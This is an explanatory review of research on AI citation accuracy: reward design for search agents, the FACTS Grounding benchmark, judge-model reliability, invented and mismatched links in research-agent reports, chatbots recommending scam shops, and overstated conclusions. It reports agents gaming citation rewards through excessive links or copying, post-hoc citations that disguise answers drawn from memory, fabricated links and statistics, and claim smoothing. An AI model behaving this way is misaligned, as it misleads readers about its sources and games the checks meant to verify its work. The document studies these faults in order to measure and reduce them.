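Many later search agents learned from a simpler reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, point out that an agent can earn this reward with a shortcut or a lucky guess. Their method breaks each training question into single facts. A fact counts only if the agent names every person or thing involved, the pages it cites support the fact, and a chain of supported facts connects it to the final answer. The reward is then

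R = (1 − α) × A + α × A × S

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the share of facts that count, divided by the best share among the agent's attempts at the same question. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.3. A wrong answer earns nothing, a right answer with no supported facts earns 0.7, and a right answer with the best available support earns 1.

The extra reward also improved the answers. On BrowseComp, a difficult test of web searching, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 24.8%, compared with 18.9% for the same model trained only on final answers.

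Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used rewards to train a much smaller agent to write long reports. A second model kept revising the grading criteria, and a separate reward encouraged citations that support the relevant claims. During this training, the agent's score rose from 72.3 to 88.3 on a test of scientific literature reviews that includes citation quality. OpenAI's research agent scored 79.6.

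A model trained this way learns whatever the reward measures, which may differ from good citing:

- **Too many links.** Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages per answer, because an agent could otherwise raise its reward by citing a huge number of them. Their judge model also reads all the cited pages together, so the reward does not check that each link is beside the right sentence.
- **Copying.** Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies retrieved text word for word. This increases citation precision but makes for a poor report, so their changing criteria can penalise it.
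- **Loose marking.** The judge model in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) may rate a sentence "fully supported" when the source supports only most of its information, although such a sentence would fail the attribution test. Correct formatting also makes up 40% of that paper's citation reward.

### Correct citations the model did not rely on

A source can support a sentence without having influenced it. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany. It may have written this from what it learned in training and then picked a passage that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. The citation is correct, but it misleads readers about where the answer came from.

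They tested for it on Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from sources:

1. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage among its sources.

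If the model now cited the altered passage for the same phrase, Wallat and colleagues took this as a sign that it was matching words rather than using the source's content. When they added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited it in 12% of cases, compared with 57% for passages it had considered relevant but not cited and 55% for passages it had already cited for something else. These percentages exclude the 30% to 37% of cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

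Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on smaller models and added a control without the planted phrase. A model will often cite a passage again if it already cites it elsewhere in the answer, so the 55% figure may be a poor measure of the planted words' effect. When the phrase was added to a relevant but uncited passage, Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation to that passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on a set of web texts. In one case, it had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

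Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers. None was measurably better than the original model on this test, and one was three percentage points worse on the web texts. They conclude that faithful citing needs its own reward. But they switched off the agents' searching, so the agents may behave differently in normal use.

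These tests show that small additions can attract citations, but they are weaker evidence that the original answers came from memory. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

For a simple fact, such as Berlin being the capital of Germany, a reader may not care how the model arrived at it as long as the cited page confirms it. Wallat and colleagues are more concerned about law and medicine, where documents are complex and it can be hard to tell whether a passage supports an answer.

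A chatbot that answers from memory may also miss changes to the source it cites. If the invented shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 and updates its page, this chatbot may still say 30 days, while one that uses the page will give the new limit. Before the change, both would have given the right answer with the right citation, so checking their citations would not have revealed the difference. The shop can test for this in advance by changing the number in a private copy of the page and seeing whether the answer changes.

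### When the source itself is bad

Anthropic's feature leaves the quality of sources to the developer. The note "This is a trustworthy document" in its documentation's sample request is just text the developer typed. A developer who supplies only checked documents has a closed collection, as GOV.UK Chat does with official guidance. Google's tools allow this too. Google Cloud's documentation shows that the same kind of response can draw on a retrieval tool instead of a search of the open web, where nobody has checked the pages beforehand.

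Shopping is a good test of the difference, because fake shops are made to look like real ones. In September 2026 the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity five kinds of shopping questions about 151 brands. The Verge reported the results in November. According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, a risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Since risky sites appeared in about 9% of the 6,795 answers, roughly 5% of all answers recommended one.

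Podqi sells brand protection, so alarming results help its business. One of the brands it tested, Madhappy, is a client, as Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) reports. Podqi also wrote the questions instead of collecting them from real users. Its definition of "risky" is broad. Of the 718 domains it flagged, 351 were fraudulent and 367 were inactive, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*. Podqi counts inactive domains because anyone could buy one and open a fake shop there.

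But other tests found the same kind of problem. In July, the firm Searchable published results from more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. Infobae reports that about one in 15 answers containing web addresses gave a dead link or led to a copy of the retailer's site or a different business. Perplexity again did worst, at 10%, but ChatGPT did slightly better than Gemini. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT linking to copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. TechSpot says such sites take orders, deliver nothing and steal the buyer's payment details.

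The open web misleads chatbots more on some subjects than others. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Such stories may attract fact-checks that a search can find, whereas a fake shop for a small brand probably does not. In Podqi's test, answers about large brands showed risky sites about half as often. According to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*, chatbots did especially badly on questions about a brand's regional websites, showing risky sites in 16% of answers. Some of these answers concerned brands that have no regional shops.

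A citation can point accurately to an unreliable source. In Podqi's test, ChatGPT warned that fake Birkenstock shoes were common on cut-price marketplaces, then cited a dead domain with Birkenstock's name in it. If a fake shop's page claims to be a brand's official store, a chatbot that repeats the claim and cites the page accurately can pass the attribution test. Rewards for supported citations would not penalise it either.

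Google noted in response to the findings that Gemini shows links so users can check its answers. But a link to a fake shop takes the customer to the scam, where the page will appear to confirm what the chatbot said. Podqi advises shoppers to start from a brand's main website and find its regional shops from there.

Podqi identified risky sites by examining their domain records, redirects, security certificates and prices. An agent allowed to buy goods would need similar checks before paying, because reading a fake shop's page more accurately would not reveal that the shop is fake.

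## FACTS Grounding: scoring answers against a supplied document

A citation feature can attach a real source to a sentence that the source does not support. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind (2024), measures how often models go beyond their source. It gives the model a document, so the model does not need to search, and checks whether the document supports everything in the answer. It also tests whether the answer is detailed enough to be useful.

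### How an answer gets its score

The benchmark has 1,719 examples. Google published 860 and kept 859 private so that developers can't tune their models to the whole set. Each example has an instruction, a document and a request. In one, the document is a French hospital's study comparing pregnancies in women over 40 with those in women aged 25 to 35. The instruction is to use only this text, and the request is for a summary of the outcomes for three kinds of complication.

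The documents average 2,500 tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), or about 1,900 English words, and can be as long as 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. They cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. Jacovi and colleagues left out requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so the tasks are simpler than many of the tax questions people ask GOV.UK Chat.

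One stage of scoring disqualifies answers that do not meet the user's request and counts them as inaccurate. Without this stage, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the model could reply that the company faced challenges. The financial report supports that reply, but the reply does not explain why revenue fell.

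In the first version, three judge models made this decision and disqualified an answer only if all three rejected it. Each judge matched the human verdict on just 67% to 70% of 450 test answers, so requiring all three to agree limits wrongful disqualifications but lets many weak answers through. Disqualifying answers lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

The other stage applies something close to the attribution test to the whole answer. Each judge reads the document, the request and the answer, and passes the answer only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The final score is the share of answers that pass, averaged across the judges.

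A single unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so a model's score can be much lower than the share of its claims that the document supports. If each answer makes ten claims, the document supports 97% of all claims, and the errors fall at random, only about 74% of the answers would pass.

### What version 2 changed

Version 2, released in December 2025, uses the same examples. Cheng and colleagues replaced the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revised the judges' instructions. They compared the old and new judges on 320 answers that people had already rated, 252 as grounded and 68 as not grounded. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues give for each judge.

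| Judge | Version | Ungrounded answers passed, of 68 | Grounded answers failed, of 252 | Share of all answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 58 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 48 | 29 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 49 | 54 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 35 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 22 | 69 | 64% |

The old judges missed most of the ungrounded answers. The new ones caught many more but also failed more good answers. On this set, the old judges would have given an average score of 86% and the new ones 70%, while people passed 79% of the answers.

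Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model scored 74.2% under version 2. Stricter judging could explain the whole drop.

Cheng and colleagues chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded answers. Raw agreement with people would have hidden the old judges' weakness. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 81% of answers, more than any other judge in the table, because it passed nearly everything and most answers were grounded.

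### Documents, memory and search

Version 2 of FACTS Grounding is one of four tests in the FACTS suite. The others cover memory, web search and questions about images. The suite's overall score is the average of the four. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, keeps the private questions, runs the tests and publishes the results.

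In the memory test, models answer questions about single facts without tools, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. In the search test, every model uses the same search engine to answer questions that usually take several steps. For one question, the model must identify three boxers from their Olympic records and then add up their birth years. In both tests, a judge compares the model's short answer with a known correct one. The document test has no reference answer, because many different summaries of the same study could be fully grounded.

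The table shows results for six models in December 2025, as percentages.

| Model | Document | Memory | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |

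Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro score less than a point apart when answering from a supplied document, which is within the margin of error, but 46 points apart when answering from memory. OpenAI's o3 was good at finding facts on the web, yet nearly two-thirds of its answers about a supplied document failed. A shop that chose a model for its refund chatbot by its search score could easily end up with one that is bad at answering from the shop's own documents.

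The percentages are less useful for comparing one test with another. Cheng and colleagues kept only memory questions that five openly available models had all answered wrongly, and dropped search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Caution also lowers a score because declined questions count against a model, and Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the memory questions.

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the document test with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on search (85.6%), memory (78.9%) and the overall score (67.7%). Gemini 3 Pro had a higher overall score in December (68.8%), and the newsletter does not explain the difference. Newer models have since succeeded both leaders.

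Developers also run the test themselves. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model of the same name, whose developers tested it on the public examples with three judges they chose: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the choice of judge matters so much, a score from such a run does not belong in the same ranking as Kaggle's.

### Citation precision and recall

FACTS Grounding ignores citations. An answer passes if the document supports it, even if the reader gets no help finding the right passage. Tests of systems that do cite usually report citation precision and recall, calculated as follows:

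Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need support

Suppose the invented shop's chatbot writes ten statements about refunds, all of which need support.

| Statements | Citations | Citations that support their statement | Statements fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5, one each | 5 | 5 |
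| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Precision is 5/6, or 83%, and recall is 5/10, or 50%. A customer who opens a link will usually find support for the chatbot's claim, but half of the answer has no link that supports it.

Now suppose the chatbot attaches three links to every statement. For nine statements, one link gives full support and the other two are irrelevant. For the tenth, all three are irrelevant. Precision falls to 9/30, or 30%, while recall rises to 9/10, or 90%. Almost every statement now has a valid source, but the customer may have to open three pages to find it.

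A system can therefore raise either figure while lowering the other, by citing only its safest statements or by adding links everywhere. Recall is even harder to achieve when a statement combines facts from different pages. For example, if one page gives the refund period and another covers postage, a sentence about both needs both links.

### Whether judges agree with people

All these scores depend on judging what a source supports, and large tests usually use a model as the judge. Newer judges can do well on single facts. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each matched human verdicts on factual consistency 91% of the time. Judging a whole answer is harder, because one missed detail makes the verdict wrong.

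People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can do. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students and a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, each labelled 200 claims as factual or not. The students agreed on 73% of them. The model's labels matched one student's on 76.5% and the other's on 77%.

Some disagreements are about how strict to be. One claim in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) was that two named men went to jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The larger of two judge models found the evidence insufficient because no passage gave the men's names. The smaller model and the human annotators accepted the claim because the passages clearly described the same event. Their reading is reasonable for a news summary, but the stricter model would be right if the claim were part of a background check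 on one of the men.

A judge model's average score can look accurate even when many of its scores for individual answers are not. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. People gave its answers an average of 1.63 out of 2 for groundedness, and a GPT-5.4 judge gave 1.67. But their agreement on individual answers was only 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge scored some answers higher than people did and others lower, and the errors largely cancelled out. Such a judge may be good enough for comparing two chatbots, but not for deciding whether to send a particular answer or make a particular payment.

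Jacovi and colleagues also found that the three original judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers, which is why the benchmark uses several judges. The two current judges come from Google and OpenAI, so Anthropic's models have no judge from their own company. Neither FACTS paper measures whether judges favour every model from their own company. If they do, a preference of the original size would add about 1.6 points to a model's two-judge average, which is less than the margin of error for most models.

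Differences in strictness between the judge models matter more. On the public examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 71% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, while GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, passed 50%.

Actions may be easier to judge than claims. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens. People and judge models rarely disagreed about whether an agent had completed its task, but they disagreed more often about whether it had seen the necessary evidence and based its claims on it, especially when the evidence was visual, such as an icon or a page layout. For example, reviewers can check whether a £50 refund reached the customer's account, but they may still disagree about whether the refund page justified it.

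### Small models built for checking

A large general model is an expensive judge to run on every answer. Dedicated checkers only estimate whether a source supports a statement. MiniCheck is a small model that was trained to do this on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims. When it appeared in 2024, it could match GPT-4, then a leading model, at the task. HHEM, from the software company Vectara, scores a summary from 0 to 1 for how consistent it is with its source.

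The main public test of such checkers, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing gives 50%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best single model in standings from November 2026, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.5%. Their own product, which combines three models, also scored 79.5%. A version of nimble a third of the size scored less than two points lower.

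Results vary widely by material. The top six published systems scored about 90% on one dataset but only about 60% on ExpertQA, which is built from specialists' questions. They scored 64% to 68% on summaries of full-length news articles. Jacovi and colleagues had cited such checkers' trouble with long texts as a reason not to rely on them for FACTS Grounding.

Hobbs and Hinson also ran two fast commercial models on their own. Each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If a chatbot made 90 supported statements and 10 unsupported ones, a checker with those rates would flag about 17, including 10 false alarms, and miss about three unsupported ones. An editor could use the flags to decide which statements to check. But if a shop's agent paid refunds only when the checker raised no flag, it would still pay some unsupported refunds and delay many valid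 ones.

Vectara also ranks general models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. Hobbs and Hinson report that on 22 October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Newer models did not always have lower rates. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was at 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The two rankings can also conflict. GPT-4.1 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vectara's list, with a hallucination rate of 5.6%, but far worse on the FACTS document test, where it scored 45.6% to Gemini's 74.2%. The tests use different tasks and judges, so a company choosing a model should test candidates on its own documents.

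### When a perfect score still misleads

FACTS Grounding scores answers against the supplied document, even if the document is out of date. If the invented shop supplies its old refund page, the outdated answer of "60 days" passes, while a model that answers with the current limit of "30 days" fails because it was instructed to use only the document.

Keeping to the document can't correct the mistake of choosing the wrong one. An answer can also pass despite leaving out an important exception, if the judges consider it responsive and find that the document supports everything it says.

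The students' policy chatbot shows how large the gap between groundedness and correctness can be. Human raters gave its answers 1.63 out of 2 for groundedness but only 1.24 for correctness. The judge model was also less reliable when scoring correctness than groundedness. It gave higher correctness scores than the human raters did, and its agreement with them was only slightly better than chance.

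The suite's search test covers part of what the document test leaves out, because the model has to find its own sources. But the judge receives only the final answer and the expected one. A model that gives the right sum of the boxers' birth years gets full credit whether it found the years on a reliable page or an unreliable one, or guessed.

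## Research agents: what happens when their citations are checked

A research agent runs many searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. Vendors often call this "deep research". Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the job to searching, fetching a page and stopping. A search returns only each result's title, address and a short extract, or snippet. The agent sees the whole page only if it fetches it, so it can cite a page it has never opened.

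Suppose the invented shop asks a research agent whether a longer refund period would raise sales. The agent answers yes in its report and links to a retail study. The linked page may never have existed, or it may be about delivery times. The agent may have found the right study but attached the wrong link while drafting. Or the study may support the claim only for expensive clothing, while two other studies in the report's source list found no effect. A program can catch a missing page in a second, but catching the overstated conclusion requires reading all three studies. Researchers published tests for each of these faults in 2026.

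### Links to pages that never existed

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked about 23,000 links that ten systems gave when answering DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Two were research agents, one from OpenAI and one that Google built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other eight were ordinary models with web search, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

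A program requested each page. If the request failed, the program looked up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. Rao and colleagues counted the link as dead if the archive held a copy from any date, since the page had once existed, and as invented if it held none. They did not count pages that merely blocked automated requests.

The research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the models with ordinary search. The whole gap comes from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of them. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 4.8% of its links with ordinary search. Google's agent gave 113 links per question on average, so a typical report would have had about 15 links to pages that never existed. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight search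 models.

Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent writing in many steps blends the addresses it has retrieved into new ones that look right, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They could not see inside either system to check. The failed links from OpenAI's agent are consistent with it retrieving what it cites, since about two-thirds had archived copies, as would be expected from searching a slightly outdated index. For four of OpenAI's ordinary search models, no failed link had an archived copy, though each sample held only 300 to 400 links.

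Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive can inflate the rate of invented links, because a real page that nobody saved counts as invented.

They also asked three models with search 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. The share of links that failed, either because they were dead or because they were invented, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst in health care, where 17.4% of its links failed, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

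Broken links are the easiest of these faults to repair. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that labels a link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They gave it to the same three models so each could test its links and replace the bad ones while answering 435 of the expert questions. The share of confirmed broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

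The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unclassified links from the earlier test in a full browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, one or two more links in every hundred would still have been broken. The tool also helps only if the model acts on its warnings. GPT-5 nano, a very small model, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work. A stricter remedy is to let an agent cite only pages it has fetched, much as Anthropic's citation feature allows only documents that the developer supplied.

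### Real pages that do not support the sentence

Links were much more reliable in a test of newer models a month later. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in the same kind of research agent. For 12 of the models, at least 94% of links worked, and one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed.

The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PwC, then checked what was on the pages. A program splits each report into sentences, pairs every sentence with its citations and fetches the cited pages. A judge model checks whether each page is on the same topic as the sentence, and then whether it supports the sentence's facts. The score for the second check is a form of citation precision. The table gives percentage scores for eight of the models.

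| Model | Links that work | Pages on the right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

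For the 11 leading commercial models, the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 39% to 77%. GPT-5.4's links almost always led to a working page on the right subject, but more than half the time the claim was not on that page. Three open models did worse overall, producing a report with usable citations for only 17% to 40% of questions.

All these models now have successors, but newer models do not always cite better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2.

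The judge gives a sentence no credit if the cited page contradicts it, does not mention the fact, or leaves the matter uncertain. A true sentence with the wrong link therefore fails just as an invented one does, so a score of 48% does not mean that 52% of the sentences were false.

Other rules may also lower the scores. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and one link, and the linked page supports only the last sentence. The agent gets one pass and two failures, although a reader might have taken the first two sentences as introduction. This rule penalizes a model that cites once per paragraph more than one that cites every sentence, so even the ranking partly reflects citation style. The judge also scores each link separately, so a sentence that needs two pages to support it could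 fail on both links.

Page length may matter too. The topic judge is given only the first 5,000 characters of a page, about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the fact check, but if the same limit applied, that judge would miss any support further down a long page.

The sample also seems smaller than the 130 questions Onweller and colleagues drew on. Every success rate they report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered about 30 questions. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. With a more lenient judge, the large gap between the share of pages on the right topic and the share of facts supported would probably remain, but the exact percentages might change.

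### The effect of searching more

To test whether an agent that searches longer writes a better-supported report, Onweller and colleagues limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table shows the percentage of citations that supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
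| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points, about four-fifths of its starting value, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 22, just over a quarter. At every depth, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic. The agents kept finding suitable pages but became worse at matching facts to them.

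Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, because a model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix up facts or credit them to the wrong source. The reports may also have become more specific. An agent that has made two searches can write only a few fairly general sentences, while one that has made 150 may include many specific figures, any of which could fail the citation check.

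For GPT-5.4, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Over half of its drop came between 2 and 10 tool calls, and most of the rest came between 100 and 150. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main test, where the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls. That is close to its result here with 10 calls and far above its result with 150.

Ordinary chatbots show a milder version of the same problem. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 user prompts and had a judge model rate the answers from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 825 of the prompts, and GPT-5.3 for only 140. On the prompts where each model chose to search, GPT-5.3's factuality score rose from 2.81 without search to 3.50 with it. Claude's fell from 3.41 to 3.29, although its answers became more complete. Grok-4.3 and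 DeepSeek-v4-flash also became more factual when they searched. Search often helps, then, but using it more doesn't guarantee a better answer.

Amani and colleagues also found that the model drew some claims from search results it did not cite.

### Finding the step that introduced the fault

Many research systems are teams of agents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one agent plans the report, others search, others write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final text. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to the game of telephone, where a message changes as it passes from person to person. They built a method for finding which agent changed the information.

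The method compares each agent's output only with what that agent received, and treats the input as correct. A judge model looks for passages in the input that support a given sentence and then checks whether the citations came through with the facts. It can find four kinds of fault:

- The input does not support the sentence, which Hirsch and colleagues call hallucination. One report credited a Japanese consumer study with findings that were not in the agent's notes.
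- The sentence depends on a note that had no citation itself.
- The note had a citation, but the agent dropped it. One orchestrator reworded a note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and left out the link to the letter.
- The sentence has a citation that covers only part of it. One note cited a PwC press release for a $1 billion investment in AI and for the investment's share of annual income. The press release gave only the first figure.

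The method traces a fault back from a sentence in the final report that its citations do not support. It tests the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator passed on its notes faithfully, the method tests the agent that wrote them, and so on until it finds a fault or reaches a source page.

One trace began with a sentence saying that the US Space Force planned to put its data on objects near the Moon into shared databases. The orchestrator had accurately summarised a researcher's note, which accurately repeated a summary from the search tool, but the search tool had made up the plan. The sentence cited three real articles, and a reader would have had to read them to discover that none mentioned the plan.

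Rewording can hide a fabrication even better. In another trace, a research agent made up commands for a scheduling feature in Google's cloud software and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator then reduced the commands to a vague remark about schedules, so a technician could no longer try them and perhaps discover that they were false.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to the three open systems that led the DeepResearch Bench rankings in May 2026, using 20 questions.

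| System | Models inside | Sentences their citations support | Faults from the orchestrator | Faults that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | GPT-5.2, Nemotron Nano 30B | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

The first column of results is citation recall. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most faults were lost or incomplete citations, not fabrications. The information was in the agent's notes, but the reader could not trace it to a source. In TrajectoryKit, which uses one small model throughout, most faults were fabrications, often a precise but false statistic attached to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues think the model's strength explains this difference better than the system's design does, but they did not test the same system with different models.

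AI-Q's orchestrator gets a large share of the blame partly because of how the errors were traced. The trace works backwards and stops at the first fault, so if a researcher agent invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator is blamed. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's work separately, AI-Q's researchers made mistakes in 71% of sentences and its orchestrator in 31%.

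AI-Q's most reliable material, text copied from a single document, had an error rate of about 4%. The rate was 62% when the search tool summarised several documents at once. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. On a larger set of 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Adding one instruction not to use information without a citation did about as well on recall. The gain in recall is not much larger than the margin of error, so the experiment needs repeating.

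AI-Q's precision of 88% is hard to reconcile with the 59% that Onweller and colleagues found for GPT-5.2, the model that writes AI-Q's final reports, but both the systems and the tests differ. Hirsch and colleagues use different judging instructions and saved copies of the pages the agent retrieved, so later changes to a page don't count against the agent. Their method can also err, since it gave the same verdict as people on only 76% of 50 sentences.

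Tracing also requires a record of every step, which outsiders often lack. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### Conclusions stronger than their sources

A report can pass all these checks and still mislead. In a report on protecting self-driving cars from fake satellite signals, Google's research agent concluded that combining satellite navigation with motion sensors and laser mapping "ensures" that even a perfect fake cannot succeed. Its sources showed that the combination often detects or limits such attacks, but they also described failures and delays.

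*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. An agent smooths a conclusion when it draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support the conclusion, but states it more strongly or broadly than the evidence as a whole allows. The paper's method, SmoothScore, measures how far a report's main conclusions go beyond its cited documents.

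One of their examples answers a question about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The question was whether this would become the main way to improve models that reason step by step. The method handled one of the report's conclusions as follows:

1. **Extraction.** A model picked out the report's main conclusions, keeping any hedges. One was that reinforcement learning "will become a mainstream component" of training, especially where a program can check the answers.
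2. **Supporting search.** An agent went through every cited document for evidence in favour and found 61 items. In one, a model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during such training.
3. **Sceptical search.** A second agent went through the same documents for anything that contradicted or limited the conclusion and found 77 items. In one, researchers had built a strong reasoning model from only 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning.
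4. **Grouping.** The method sorted the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point sat side by side. On tasks with checkable answers, 31 items were in favour and 9 against. Other groups covered the reliability of the checking program and the cost of training.
5. **Scoring.** A judge model, GPT-5, gave the conclusion a 2 out of 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence. A 1 means the conclusion can stand as written, a 2 means it needs a caveat, and a 3 means its scope or certainty has to change. A 4 means it needs substantial narrowing or should be a mixed conclusion, and a 5 means it has to be replaced.

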